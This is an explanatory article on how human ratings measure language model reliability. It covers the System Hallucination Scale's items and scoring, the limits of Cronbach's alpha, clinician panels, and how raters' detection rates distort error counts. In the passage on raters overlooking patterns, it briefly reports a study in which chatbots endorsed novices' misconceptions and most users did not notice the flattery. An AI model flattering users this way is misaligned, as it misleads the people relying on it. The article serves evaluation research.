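# Human ratings of language model reliability: how raters, framing and prompting change the score

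## What a human rating of reliability measures

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that write text in reply to a question or an instruction. They sometimes state things that are false or that no source supports, which researchers commonly call hallucination. One way researchers assess how far people can rely on a model is to have volunteers, paid workers or specialists read its answers or talk to it, then fill in a questionnaire or mark the errors they find. The resulting scores record the raters' judgment, and how closely that judgment follows the facts depends on who the raters are and the conditions they work under.

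### Perceived and actual reliability

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. It replies in three clear paragraphs, advising her to avoid regular use and to ask a pharmacist. In support, it cites a 2019 clinical trial, with authors, journal and page numbers. The advice is sound, but the trial never took place. The model assembled a plausible reference from names and words that tend to occur together. She does not look it up, and when asked on a form how far she agrees that "the information was reliable", she ticks the highest of five boxes.

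Her tick is a valid record of perceived reliability, which is how reliable a person judges a model's output to be. Actual reliability is how often the output is correct and supported, established independently of anyone's impression. Because it is a frequency, it cannot be measured from a single answer. This answer would fail any check of its sources but pass a check of its advice, and neither result can be inferred from her tick.

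*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested a case close to this one. In the study, 303 people typed their own questions into a website, which passed them to ChatGPT-4 and returned answers of up to three sentences. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the site replaced the relevant links with links from other participants' questions, so the pages existed but had nothing to do with the answer. On a ten-point scale, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In the regression, having a citation added 0.39 points and its being random subtracted 0.27, so an answer with an irrelevant link still scored about 0.12 points higher than one with no link. That difference is small, and it looks more certain than it is because the analysis treated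 some 3,040 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten. The study gives stronger evidence that participants rarely checked citations, since they moved the mouse over one, which was enough to show its web address, in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any.

People who set out to evaluate references can be lax too. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people assess chatbot answers, describes evaluators who gave a positive score to an answer with mediocre references, and others whose written explanations did not match their scores. Checking can also fail. Maxim Topaz, a health-AI researcher at Columbia University, told the journalist 林 (*AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 2026) that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked all the references because he knew the risk. He still missed an invented one, which a journal editor queried. A rater's detection rate, the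 share of real errors that the rater notices, can be below 100% even for an expert who is looking for them.

Invented references were common in 2025. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that scientific papers from that year contained 146,932 of them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 3–13% of the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents that are no longer recent had probably never existed. These rates are already partly out of date. In the same study, three models reduced their broken links to below 1% when given a tool for testing links, and Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for 28 November carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The example remains useful whatever the current rate, because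 few errors are as easy to establish as a citation to a trial that does not exist.

### Consistency, validity and ground truth

The form in the example is a rating instrument, a fixed set of questions or statements, called items, with a fixed scoring rule. Her five boxes, which run from strong disagreement to strong agreement, form a Likert scale. The scoring rule turns the ticks into numbers, often one to five, and adds or averages them.

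Psychologists use "reliability" in a different sense, calling a questionnaire reliable when its results repeat across items, raters or occasions. "Consistency of measurement" is a plainer name for that property, and it leaves "reliability" free to describe the model. If ten readers all miss the invented trial and give the top rating, their ratings are perfectly consistent but mistaken. When a paper on trust in language models reports a reliability of 0.90, the number describes the questionnaire's consistency and does not mean that the models were right nine times out of ten.

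Validity is how well the evidence supports the meaning someone gives to a score. If the meaning is "these users felt they could rely on the answers", evidence that the users understood the items and answered with some care is strong support. If the meaning is "this model makes few errors", someone has to establish which answers were right, and the scores have to rise and fall with those verdicts. This second kind of evidence is called criterion validity. The verdicts are the ground truth, and they must rest on evidence other than the rating being tested. For the trial, a search of the journal's index provides the ground truth in a minute. Checking the advice requires a pharmacist and a set of guidelines, and for much of what people ask a chatbot, nobody has a verdict.

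### What goes into a score

Readers who rate the same chatbot will not all give it the same score, partly because the readers themselves differ. One may know pharmacology, and another may mark generously out of habit. Ratings also depend on framing, which is how an answer, its source or the task is presented. The links in the citation experiment changed the ratings even though the same model wrote all the answers. Prompts affect the score too, since a model looks better when people ask it for the capital of France than when they ask for a trial in a narrow field. Chance adds further variation, because raters misread items or get tired, and many chatbots word their answer differently each time they get the same question. A published average combines all these effects with the model's own contribution. Researchers can estimate the separate shares, which statisticians call variance components,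 only if they vary raters, framing and prompts separately.

Adding raters reduces the error from these influences when they cause random spread, but not when they cause a shared bias. If individual raters typically miss the "right" score by one point on a five-point scale, some too high and some too low, independently of one another, the average of five raters will typically be off by about 0.45 points, and the average of a hundred by 0.1. But if nearly everyone overlooks the invented trial and therefore scores the answer half a point too high, the average will stay half a point too high however many raters there are. A large sample can even make a shared bias more misleading, because people may trust the average more when its margin of error is narrow.

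### Why people use ratings at all

Counting errors is often better than asking raters, but it requires a reference to check replies against. Automated fact-checking works only where a suitable body of reference texts exists, as Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point out in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. This excludes most open-ended advice, reasoning and forecasting. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, have answer keys, but their questions are not the ones a particular user will ask. In medicine, a reply can match the key and still be wrong for a particular patient.

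The other reason is that people act on what they perceive. The woman in the example will take her tablets according to what she believes about the answer. People may be harmed if they trust a false answer, and they don't benefit from a correct answer they distrust. A developer who wants to know whether an interface makes errors easy or hard to spot needs to ask users, because an error count doesn't show this. Perceived reliability is the right measure for this purpose, but it is a mistake to read it as an error rate, since raters cannot report errors they have not noticed.

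### The instruments in use

Many of today's short questionnaires about software are modelled on the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke published in 1996. It has ten items, alternately favourable and unfavourable, each with five answer options, and gives a total from 0 to 100. The total measures how usable people find a system; task speed and errors are measured separately. The System Causability Scale of 2020 applied the same format to the explanations that AI systems give, and the System Hallucination Scale of Müller and colleagues applies it to the perceived reliability of language models.

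Trust scales have a broader scope. Older ones, such as the Trust in Automation Scale of 2000, cover automated systems in general, while newer ones are specific to language models or to one use of them. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro et al., 2025) presents an index with an emotional component (closeness) and a cognitive component (reliance). *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed et al., 2026) presents a questionnaire for health advice alone.

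*Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* (Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, 2025) presents PT-LLM-8, a scale that measures how much people trust the language model they use most. It has one item for each of eight dimensions adapted from a technical framework for testing models: truthfulness, privacy, fairness, safety, robustness, transparency, accountability and compliance with the law, which replaces the framework's machine ethics. Each item completes the sentence "I trust my primary LLM will…", and respondents answer from 0 to 10. The researchers recruited 966 people in the United Kingdom and kept 752 after removing incomplete answers, failed attention checks and people who neither used a model often nor depended on one. The sample therefore largely excludes people who distrust these systems enough to avoid them.

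The scale's Cronbach's alpha is 0.90. Alpha is a coefficient, usually between 0 and 1, that rises as the items of a questionnaire vary together. In its standardised form it depends on just two things, the number of items *k* and their average correlation *r*:

alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With eight items and the average correlation of 0.55 that Yankouskaya and colleagues report, this gives 0.91. Two items with the same correlation would give only 0.71. Adding up items reduces the effect of accidental errors on single items, which is the main argument for using a total score.

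But items can also vary together because respondents answer all of them from one general impression. In the PT-LLM-8 data, ratings of factual accuracy correlate at 0.66 with ratings of how securely the model handles personal data, which ordinary users can hardly observe. This looks like a halo effect, in which a general impression influences judgments of separate qualities, but the correlation doesn't prove it, because respondents rated different products and some may really be better on both counts. The study's other comparisons do not resolve this. Personality and self-confidence together accounted for about 10% of the variation in total scores, while usefulness in private life and at work, self-rated skill and frequency of use accounted for 24%. People who used both voice and text had total scores about eight points higher, out of 80, than people who only typed. The scale's stated purpose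 is to measure perception. The researchers did not compare its scores with any model's accuracy, so it has no criterion validity as a measure of actual reliability.

In error labelling, paid annotators read an answer beside its source material and mark what is false or unsupported, either with a yes or no for the whole answer or passage by passage. The annotators are often crowdworkers, who do small tasks online. In the RAGTruth dataset, annotators marked passages in answers that a model wrote from retrieved documents. Labels come closer to actual reliability than impressions do, because the annotator has something to compare the answer with. But annotators can miss errors, so a model that makes 100 errors, of which they catch 60, scores the same as a model that makes 60 errors, all of which they catch.

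### Clinicians' panels

In medicine, the raters are usually a small panel of doctors using a Likert scale. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed how 71 studies carried out such ratings, 26 on clinical uses and 45 on public health, selected from 4,347 records. A figure of 76 studies also circulates, but it comes from the review's preprint, which used a narrower search that returned 1,306 records. The review covers only studies published up to July 2025, and 70 of the 71 tested a version of ChatGPT, so it is a guide to method and provides little evidence about current models.

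The review's counts add up to 47 of 71 panels with five members or fewer, including 22 with only one or two. In a small panel, each rater's habits strongly affect the average. If one doctor marks two points lower than the others, the average falls by 0.67 in a panel of three but by only 0.07 in a panel of thirty. In 51 studies, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty. The five-point Likert scale was the most common format, used in 24 studies, while 23 used scoring rules that the researchers had written for the study. Few studies used previously validated questionnaires.

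The panels also meant different things by reliability. Yang and colleagues sorted the criteria into accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency, and found that "usefulness" meant relevance in some studies and completeness or clarity in others. Five studies did not define their criteria. In some studies, clinicians judged how well patients would understand an answer, though patients are better placed to judge that. Raters checked whether the facts were right in 45 studies, but only ten studies had a criterion that covered evidence and sources. A doctor on one of the other panels could have followed the instructions fully and approved the advice about ibuprofen without looking for the trial.

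In both fields, the researchers who ran these panels most often named their raters' subjectivity as a limitation. They also regularly mentioned having too few raters and no standard criteria. Only one of the 71 studies listed sensitivity to how the questions to the model were worded, though every panel's scores depended on which questions the model was asked.

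## Choosing the questions and scoring the answers

Researchers who want people to rate a model can write their own questions, as many of the clinicians' panels did, or use a published questionnaire. The System Hallucination Scale (SHS) is a good one to examine because Müller and colleagues have made its items, scoring code and answer counts public, and because other short questionnaires share most of its problems.

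### Ten items and one total

The SHS has ten items in five pairs. Each pair covers one dimension of perceived reliability, with one statement in the model's favour and one against it. In slightly shortened form, the items are:

| Dimension | Favourable item | Unfavourable item |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Q1: the response was factually reliable | Q2: the model frequently produced false or invented information |
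| Source reliability | Q3: the sources were easy to find and verify | Q4: the model often left out or invented sources, and it was hard to tell what was real |
| Logical coherence | Q5: the reasoning had a logical structure and facts to support it | Q6: the reasoning contained unfounded or illogical steps |
| Deceptiveness | Q7: false information was easy to recognise | Q8: the model presented false information confidently and misleadingly |
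| Responsiveness to guidance | Q9: the rater could get more accurate answers by prompting | Q10: the model ignored instructions and went on producing false information |

Raters answer on a five-point Likert scale, which the scoring rule turns into numbers from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). If *p* is the answer to the favourable item and *n* the answer to the unfavourable one, the score for the dimension is

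*s* = (*p* − *n*) / 4

Each dimension score runs from −1 to +1, and higher is better on every dimension, including deceptiveness. The total is the mean of the five dimension scores. Adding 1 to the total and multiplying by 50 converts it to a scale from 0 to 100.

There is also a consistency indicator for each pair:

*c* = (*p* + *n*) / 4

A rater who agrees with the favourable item should disagree about as strongly with the unfavourable one, which makes *c* close to 0. Müller and colleagues count values from −0.25 to 0.25 as consistent and values beyond 0.5 in either direction as potentially inconsistent.

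Suppose a rater answers Q1 to Q10 with 1, −1, 0, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1 and −2.

| Dimension | *p* | *n* | *s* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Source reliability | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Logical coherence | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Deceptiveness | −1 | 1 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Responsiveness to guidance | 1 | −2 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

The dimension scores add up to 1, so the total is 0.20, or 60 out of 100. Someone who sees only the 60 would not know that this rater was satisfied with the facts and reasoning but had doubts about the sources and found the presentation misleading.

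The total can also make a serious failure look minor. All five dimensions have equal weight, so a model that drops from the best score to the worst on one of them loses only 20 points out of 100. A reader who found that the trial in the ibuprofen answer did not exist could give the lowest marks for sources and the highest for everything else, and the answer would still score 80. Researchers who use the scale should therefore report the dimension scores next to the total.

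The same goes for the consistency indicator. The published code averages the five values of *c* with their signs, so the 0.25 and the −0.25 in the example cancel out and the overall indicator is 0. A rater who strongly agreed with both items of one pair and strongly disagreed with both items of another would also get 0 if the other three pairs were consistent. Averaging the absolute values would avoid this. The indicator works well for single pairs. A person who ticks "strongly agree" ten times and a person who ticks the neutral box ten times both have a total of 50, but *c* is 1 on every dimension for the first and 0 for the second.

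### The validation study and its two versions

In the validation study, 47 trained experimenters supervised 193 participants, who made 386 evaluations. Participants talked to a language model for about fifteen minutes and then filled in the scale, which took 4.2 minutes on average. Cronbach's alpha was 0.87. Correlations between the dimension scores ranged from 0.42, for source reliability and responsiveness, to 0.72, for factual accuracy and source reliability.

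Those figures come from the revised paper of October 2026. In the first version, from March, Müller and colleagues gave the same coefficients for 210 participants. Removing or replacing people would normally change an alpha or a correlation at least in the second decimal place, so it is unclear whether they recalculated the coefficients or only corrected their description of the sample.

The researchers also changed how they describe what a score means. In March they labelled high scores "reliable outputs". In October they wrote of "perceived reliability" and stated that they had not established criterion validity. No new evidence against the scale had appeared in between. The March label was stronger than the study could support, because nobody had compared the scores with a count of the models' errors. The October wording is the better one to use when quoting the scale, including for data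 collected under the March label.

The detailed tables, which use the figure of 210 participants, list mean scores of 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.31 for logical coherence, 0.29 for responsiveness, 0.18 for source reliability and 0.09 for deceptiveness. The overall score is 0.24, or 62 out of 100. Participants were thus fairly satisfied with the facts and much less satisfied with the sources and the manner of presentation.

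The exact values are less certain than the order. Anyone can recalculate the means from the published percentages of participants who ticked each box, because the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means. The results are 0.28, 0.25, 0.27, 0.07 and 0.03, or 0.18 overall. They differ from the published means by more than rounding can explain. Sources and presentation score lowest in both sets, but it would be unwise to judge another system against 0.24 as a norm.

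Some participants rated the same conversation independently, which gave 42 evaluations for comparing raters. The intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when different raters give the same conversations the same scores, was 0.72 for a single rater and 0.84 for the average of a conversation's raters. Raters therefore agreed fairly well, though they may have missed the same errors.

### Why alpha cannot establish validity

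Müller and colleagues take the alpha of 0.87 as a sign that the items measure one coherent thing. That is a reasonable reading, but the coherent thing may be a mistaken impression. To see why, imagine that every answer is the sum of a general impression, which affects all *k* items alike, and an accidental error that differs from item to item. Let *V* be the variance of the raters' impressions, meaning their average squared distance from the mean, and *E* the variance of the errors on one item. With the unfavourable items reversed, the average correlation *r* is *V* / (*V* + *E*), and the earlier formula for alpha becomes

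alpha = *kV* / (*kV* + *E*)

With ten items, *V* = 0.4 and *E* = 1, alpha is 4 / 5, or 0.80. Suppose the model then adds a confident falsehood to the conversation, and the half of the raters who believe it move each of their ten answers one point in the model's favour. If being fooled is unrelated to a rater's earlier impression, this adds 0.25 to *V*, because each rater's shift is half a point above or below the average shift. Alpha rises to 6.5 / 7.5, or 0.87, so the questionnaire appears more reliable even though half the raters were fooled.

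If the falsehood fools all the raters equally, every score goes up by a point, *V* does not change and alpha stays at 0.80. A researcher could not detect the problem from alpha in either case, because the formula does not use information about which answers were true.

The System Usability Scale, the model for the SHS, shows the gap between the two properties. MeasuringU, a usability research company, reports on its website that the scale had an alpha of 0.92 in one experiment. But *SUStisfied?*, an article in the magazine of UXPA, a professional association for user-experience researchers, reports that the scale's scores predict only around 10% of task performance. That would matter only if someone used the scores instead of timing the tasks.

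A high alpha can be a poor guide to which items to keep. In the SHS tables, Q8, which covers confident and misleading falsehoods, correlates least with the rest of the scale (0.51), and removing it would leave alpha at 0.87. A developer who wanted a shorter form with the same alpha would probably drop Q8 first, even though it covers the kind of error most likely to do harm.

The evidence for the five dimensions is also thin. Müller and colleagues argue that correlations of 0.42 to 0.72 show the dimensions are related but not redundant, but a general impression plus some quirks of wording would produce much the same pattern. The history of the usability scale is a reason for caution. *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the System Usability Scale* reports that a 2009 analysis split the scale into usability and learnability, that more than 350 publications cited this result, and that later analyses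 repeatedly failed to reproduce it. Settling the matter took more than 9,000 completed questionnaires.

The SHS study also tested whether participants had made an effort. It found that they had not used the five boxes equally often, and took this as evidence of genuine evaluation rather than minimal effort. But the test rules out only one kind of carelessness, ticking boxes at random, because a person who ticks "agree" every time also uses the boxes unequally.

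### How raters read the items

Q7 reads "False or fabricated information was easy to recognize". A rater who has noticed no false information has nothing to base an answer on. Some will choose neutral, some will disagree because there was nothing to recognise, and others will agree because they assume they would have spotted an error. If they all strongly disagree with Q8, a neutral answer to Q7 gives a deceptiveness score of 0.5, strong disagreement gives 0 and strong agreement gives 1. The difference between 0 and 1 changes the total by ten points out of 100, although both raters had the same experience. Only the rater who strongly agrees, on the assumption that they would have spotted an error, gives answers that count as consistent.

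These difficulties arise both when the model made no errors and when the rater missed them, and the form can't be used to distinguish the two cases. They may also partly explain why deceptiveness had the lowest mean score of the five, since participants who could not honestly agree with Q7 lowered that score even if the model had not misled them.

On this dimension, only 61% of the paired answers fell within the consistent range, compared with 66–74% on the other four. The published percentages for each box imply that about 60% would have done so even if participants' answers to Q7 and Q8 had been unrelated, because many people chose the middle boxes and the range is wide. The reported correlation between the two items, after reversing one of them, is 0.65. Given the percentages for each box, a correlation that high would put at least 70% of the pairs within the range, so the published figures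 cannot all come from the same set of answers.

Some of the other pairs are not true opposites either. Q1 is about "the response", while Q2 is about what the model did "frequently", so a rater who found one invented date among ten good replies could reasonably disagree with both. Q4 combines three claims: that the model left sources out, that it invented them, and that the difference was hard to see. A rater may accept one and reject the others. Q5 covers both logic and facts, which is probably one reason logical coherence correlates at 0.68 with factual accuracy. Careful raters can therefore give "inconsistent" answers to a pair, and researchers should not delete such answers automatically.

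When the 47 experimenters were asked whether participants had found the items understandable, 87% said yes and the rest said yes with reservations. But about a third had needed to explain the wording at least sometimes. The experimenters could report whether participants asked for help, but not how participants interpreted the items when they didn't ask. Explanations also introduce variation, since two experimenters may explain "factually reliable" differently.

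*Plausibility as Failure*, a study at the University of Aveiro in Portugal, looked more closely at what raters do with separate criteria. Three evaluators, all researchers in communication technology, judged answers from four chatbots of 2025 without knowing which chatbot had written which answer. The work had three rounds:

- In round one, covering ten prompts, the evaluators saw named criteria such as correctness, relevance and groundedness (whether evidence supports the answer). Each came with a question and a scale from 1 for "never" to 5 for "always".
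- In round two, covering seven prompts, the researchers removed the names of the criteria, kept the questions and added some about clarity and satisfaction.
- In round three, covering six prompts about things such as invented events and documents, the evaluators reported errors with a yes or no and a description.

Two analysts then compared the scores with the evaluators' written explanations and found that the evaluators had not kept the criteria separate. When asked about correctness, the evaluators often wrote about depth, bias or consistency. They brought five other criteria into their explanations for relevance, and depth into those for groundedness. In practice, they had reduced a long list of criteria to a few overall impressions, mainly of how complete, clear and natural an answer seemed.

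The evaluators also often disagreed. For one answer about a train journey, one evaluator gave the lowest mark for relevance because the answer lacked an actual timetable. Another made a similar complaint but gave the middle mark, and the third gave the highest mark without comment. Evaluators still disagreed after the form was simplified. In round three, all three gave the same verdict on an answer about AI in schools, but for different reasons that the verdicts alone would not have shown: one thought the answer was out of date, another thought it was incomplete, and the third thought it was off topic.

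As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and tended to treat length and many references as signs of quality. None of the three evaluators objected to an answer in which Gemini correctly stated that a UNESCO charter on AI education did not exist, and then listed changes that UNESCO had supposedly made in the area.

The study's only evaluators were three members of the research team, and everyone involved reported an overwhelming workload. The analysts had to judge which criterion each explanation belonged to, and their table lists which criteria the evaluators mixed up but not how often. The drift towards surface cues could have several causes, because the researchers changed the form, the number of prompts and the kind of prompt between rounds. Despite these limits, hurried volunteers seem unlikely to separate a dozen criteria better than these evaluators, who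 were academics and knew the purpose of the study. A designer can respond by asking about fewer qualities and requiring a short reason for at least some scores.

### Favourable and unfavourable wording

Anyone who adapts the SHS or writes a new form has to decide whether to include unfavourable items. One reason to include them is that they can cancel out acquiescence, the tendency of some raters to agree with whatever statement they read. If acquiescence adds the same amount *b* to both answers in a pair, the dimension score does not change, because (*p* + *b*) − (*n* + *b*) = *p* − *n*. The consistency indicator rises by *b* / 2, which lets researchers detect the tendency. A preference for one side of the page also cancels out, provided that the boxes always run in the same direction.

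Such habits usually have small effects. MeasuringU's *Survey Respondents Prefer the Left Side of a Rating Scale* puts the typical effect of changes in wording, direction or labelling at 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. On a form with only favourable items, a shift of 0.25 points on every item would move the total by about six points out of 100. That could account for a five-point difference between two models, though it would matter little if they differed by 30.

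Unfavourable items also have drawbacks. Rejecting a negative statement does not always mean the same as accepting a positive one. For example, people who would not "forbid" something do not always say they would "allow" it. Raters may also overlook the change in direction and agree with a criticism by mistake. Researchers may forget to reverse the unfavourable answers before adding them up. For the ten answers scored above, that mistake would give a plausible score of 50 instead of the correct 60, so it could easily go unnoticed.

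Sauro and Lewis (2011), in *When designing usability questionnaires, does it hurt to be positive?*, found mistakes by respondents in 13% of the questionnaires they examined. Researchers had miscoded three of 27 data sets. MeasuringU calculates that the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 28%, because there were so few data sets. Sauro and Lewis also rewrote the System Usability Scale so that every item was favourable, and tested the new version against the original. In the larger of two experiments, 213 people tried two tasks on one of seven websites about cars or finance and then received one version at random. The versions did not differ detectably in average score, in the number of agreeing answers (1.64 per person for the original and 1.66 for the new version) or in the number of extreme answers. Alpha was 0.92 for the original and 0.96 for the new version. MeasuringU advises designers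 of new usability questionnaires to leave out unfavourable items.

The higher alpha is weak evidence, because it could come from raters making fewer mistakes or from raters repeating one impression across ten items without having to think. There is evidence that wording affects how items group together. *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the System Usability Scale* lists an analysis in which the second cluster consisted entirely of unfavourable items.

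It is also doubtful that the advice for websites applies to language models. People who can't find the price of a car generally know they have failed and can report it. People who read a fluent false answer may have no complaint, which makes it harder to tell careless approval from sincere approval. Someone who ticks the last box every time gives the model 100 on an all-favourable form but 50 on the SHS, where the pattern is also obvious from *c*. The balanced form therefore seems better for rating reliability, as long as software reverses the scores for unfavourable items and each of those items makes only one claim.

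### Ratings, choices and scale length

Researchers can show raters two answers and ask which is more reliable, rather than asking for numerical scores. The main advantage is that a rater's strictness doesn't affect the result. A harsh rater who would score the two answers 2 and 3 and a lenient rater who would score them 4 and 5 both choose the second.

Statisticians often use the Bradley–Terry model to turn many such choices into a ranking. The model assigns each system a positive strength. If two systems have strengths *a* and *b*, the probability that a rater prefers the first is *a* / (*a* + *b*), so a system with strength 3 should win 75% of its comparisons with a system of strength 1. Doubling every strength leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the method can show how far one system is ahead of another but not whether the leader is good. If both answers in a comparison are false,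 one will still win unless the form includes an option such as "neither is reliable". The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 10 for five systems to 45 for ten.

Asking people to choose between two versions does not solve the problem of undetected errors. Many people would probably choose the ibuprofen advice with the invented trial over the same advice without it. But when a team only wants to know which of two interfaces users find more reliable, choices are often simpler and more sensitive than ratings. Müller and colleagues recommend treating SHS scores as relative indicators for comparison and monitoring. Ratings remain useful when a team wants to follow one system over time or learn whether users are complaining about sources or logic.

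A designer who chooses ratings must then decide how many steps the scale needs. Survey methodologists usually recommend five to seven, each with a label in words. Raters cannot express differences they notice if there are fewer steps, and have to invent distinctions, such as between 71 and 74, if there are many more. On the SHS, moving one answer by one box changes the total by 2.5 points out of 100, so a gap of two or three points between two individual raters means very little.

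In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared three rating scales. Twelve graduate students rated the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, in random order. Six language models also rated them. The items came from six benchmarks, including tests of summaries, moral choices and truthfulness.

| Range | Agreement among people | Agreement between people and models |
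|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.840 |

The figures are intraclass correlations. Those for people apply to the average rating of all twelve, and averaging makes the ranges look more alike than they are. The equivalent figures for a single rater are about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63. On the 25 items about truthfulness, which are the closest to a reliability rating, agreement between people and models fell to 0.57, 0.40 and 0.48.

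These results modestly favour the short range. Raters could give fractional scores on every range, such as 3.7 on the 0–5 scale, so the experiment tested the effect of the endpoints rather than the effect of having six options instead of eleven. Researchers comparing human ratings with a model's ratings, or with those from an earlier study, should use the same range for both, because rescaling a 0–5 score to 0–100 does not reproduce the score the rater would have given on the longer scale.

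### Example answers that anchor the scale

Two raters can read an item in the same way and still disagree about how good an answer must be to deserve "agree". Researchers can reduce this disagreement by showing raters scored examples before they start, such as an answer that gets a 2 because one of its three claims is false. This works well for error labelling, where the researchers have a standard they want everyone to apply. But it partly defeats the purpose of a study of perceived reliability, which is to learn what users themselves regard as reliable.

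Anchoring vignettes measure raters' standards without trying to change them. The political scientist Gary King and his colleagues set out the method in 2004, with a survey about how much say people felt they had in government. Respondents in China reported more say than respondents in Mexico. Respondents in both countries also rated several vignettes, which were short descriptions of fictional people with different amounts of political influence. Many Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of the fictional person who had the least, and when the researchers adjusted for the vignette ratings, Mexico ranked above China.

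For language models, the vignettes would be fixed answers that every rater scores along with the answer under test. Suppose there are three: a poor one with several false claims, a middling one with a single invented reference, and a sound one. Anna gives them 2, 4 and 5, and gives the test answer 4. Ben gives them 1, 2 and 4, and gives the test answer 3. Ben rates the test answer higher relative to the vignettes, although his raw score is lower. He puts it between the middling vignette and the sound one, while Anna puts it level with the middling one. Counting ties, three vignettes give seven possible positions, from below the poorest to above the best. Anna's rating falls in position 4 and Ben's in position 5.

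The method assumes that raters apply the same standard to the vignettes as to the test answer, and that they all see the vignettes in the same way. With language models, the second assumption can easily fail. If Anna does not notice the invented reference, the middling vignette looks sound to her, and the correction will treat her missed error as leniency. Researchers could point out the errors, but raters would then start looking for similar errors elsewhere, so it is safer to present the vignettes after the main rating. Even then, the vignettes correct only for differences in strictness, not for errors that raters miss.

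### Testing the items in interviews

Researchers can find bad items at little cost by watching people answer them. In a cognitive interview, a participant thinks aloud while filling in the form, or answers questions about each item straight afterwards. The interviewer might ask what "reliable" meant to them, which part of the answer they were thinking of, and whether they looked at the sources and, if not, how they decided about Q3. The researchers then rewrite the items that caused trouble and try them on new people.

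About ten interviews would probably have exposed the problem with Q7, since any participant who had noticed no errors would have had to explain what their answer referred to. A likely fix is to ask first whether the rater noticed any false information, and to show Q7 and Q8 only to those who say yes. The other raters would then have no deceptiveness score, and researchers would have to report how many there were, but the remaining answers would all refer to errors that raters believe they saw.

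A small number of interviews can reveal that a misunderstanding exists but not how common it is. Thinking aloud also makes people read more attentively than they would on their own, so interviews are better for finding confusing words than for estimating how carefully people will check. The written explanations in the Aveiro study served a similar purpose during the rating itself but increased the workload. Whichever method researchers use, they should recruit people like those who will take part in the main study, because a pharmacist and a patient will have trouble with different items.

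## Choosing raters: what knowledge changes

A pharmacist and a patient can understand every item on a form in the same way and still give different scores, because the pharmacist recognises errors that the patient would miss. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientist who asked a question-answering system what a diffractive optic is. The answer named "reflection, refraction, absorption, and diffusion" as the processes involved. The scientist objected that the list left out diffraction, which is how such devices work, but most readers would take the answer for competent physics.

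### What an error count records

Suppose raters simply mark each answer as right or wrong. Let *e* be the model's true error rate, *d* the raters' detection rate and *f* their false alarm rate, which is the share of correct answers that they wrongly mark as errors. Then

reported error rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The product *e* × *d* covers the real errors that raters catch, and (1 − *e*) × *f* covers the correct answers that they reject. Epidemiologists use the same relation for medical tests that miss some cases and raise false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that, in the extreme case, a grader that approves everything reports perfect accuracy, however many answers are wrong. A person who knows nothing about a subject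 and trusts fluent text approves nearly everything too.

The following example assumes no false alarms.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 20% |
| Share of errors that lay raters catch | 80% | 25% |
| Error rate that lay raters report | 8% | 5% |
| Share of errors that experts catch | 90% | 90% |
| Error rate that experts report | 9% | 18% |

Lay raters make the worse model look better. Model B makes twice as many errors as model A, so it looks better whenever raters catch its errors less than half as often as they catch A's. Lay raters put the error rates at 8% for A and 5% for B, and hiring more of them would make these figures more precise without correcting the order. Experts miss a tenth of the errors, but they miss the same share for both models and so rank them correctly.

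So even comparisons between systems, which Müller and colleagues recommend the SHS for, are safe only if raters can detect each system's errors equally well. They often can't, because some errors are easier to see than others. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts notice mistakes by a group of AI agents that scores teaching videos, by planting wrong scores among the correct ones. Experts detected 29% of the planted scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. At these rates, a system with four-point errors in 10% of its scores would have a reported error rate of 5.5%, while a system with two-point errors in 15% would have one of about 4.4%. The second system would look more reliable although it makes more errors, which might be acceptable to someone who cares mostly about large errors.

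Raters can also overlook a harmful pattern that runs through a whole conversation. Bo (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, had novices work on complex problems with chatbots that either endorsed or corrected their misconceptions. The novices did better with the chatbot that corrected them but rated the two as equally reliable, and 71% did not notice the flattery.

In principle, researchers who know *d* and *f* can correct the reported rate. Solving the formula for *e* gives

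*e* = (reported error rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. With the lay raters above, 8% divided by 0.80 gives the true 10%, and 5% divided by 0.25 gives the true 20%. But the correction needs a separate detection rate for each model. If researchers pool 100 answers from each model, the raters will have caught 13 of 30 errors, or 43%. Dividing both reported rates by 0.43 gives about 18% for model A and 12% for model B, which still ranks the models in the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines the same problem in automatic graders, where using one calibration for different models can reverse a comparison.

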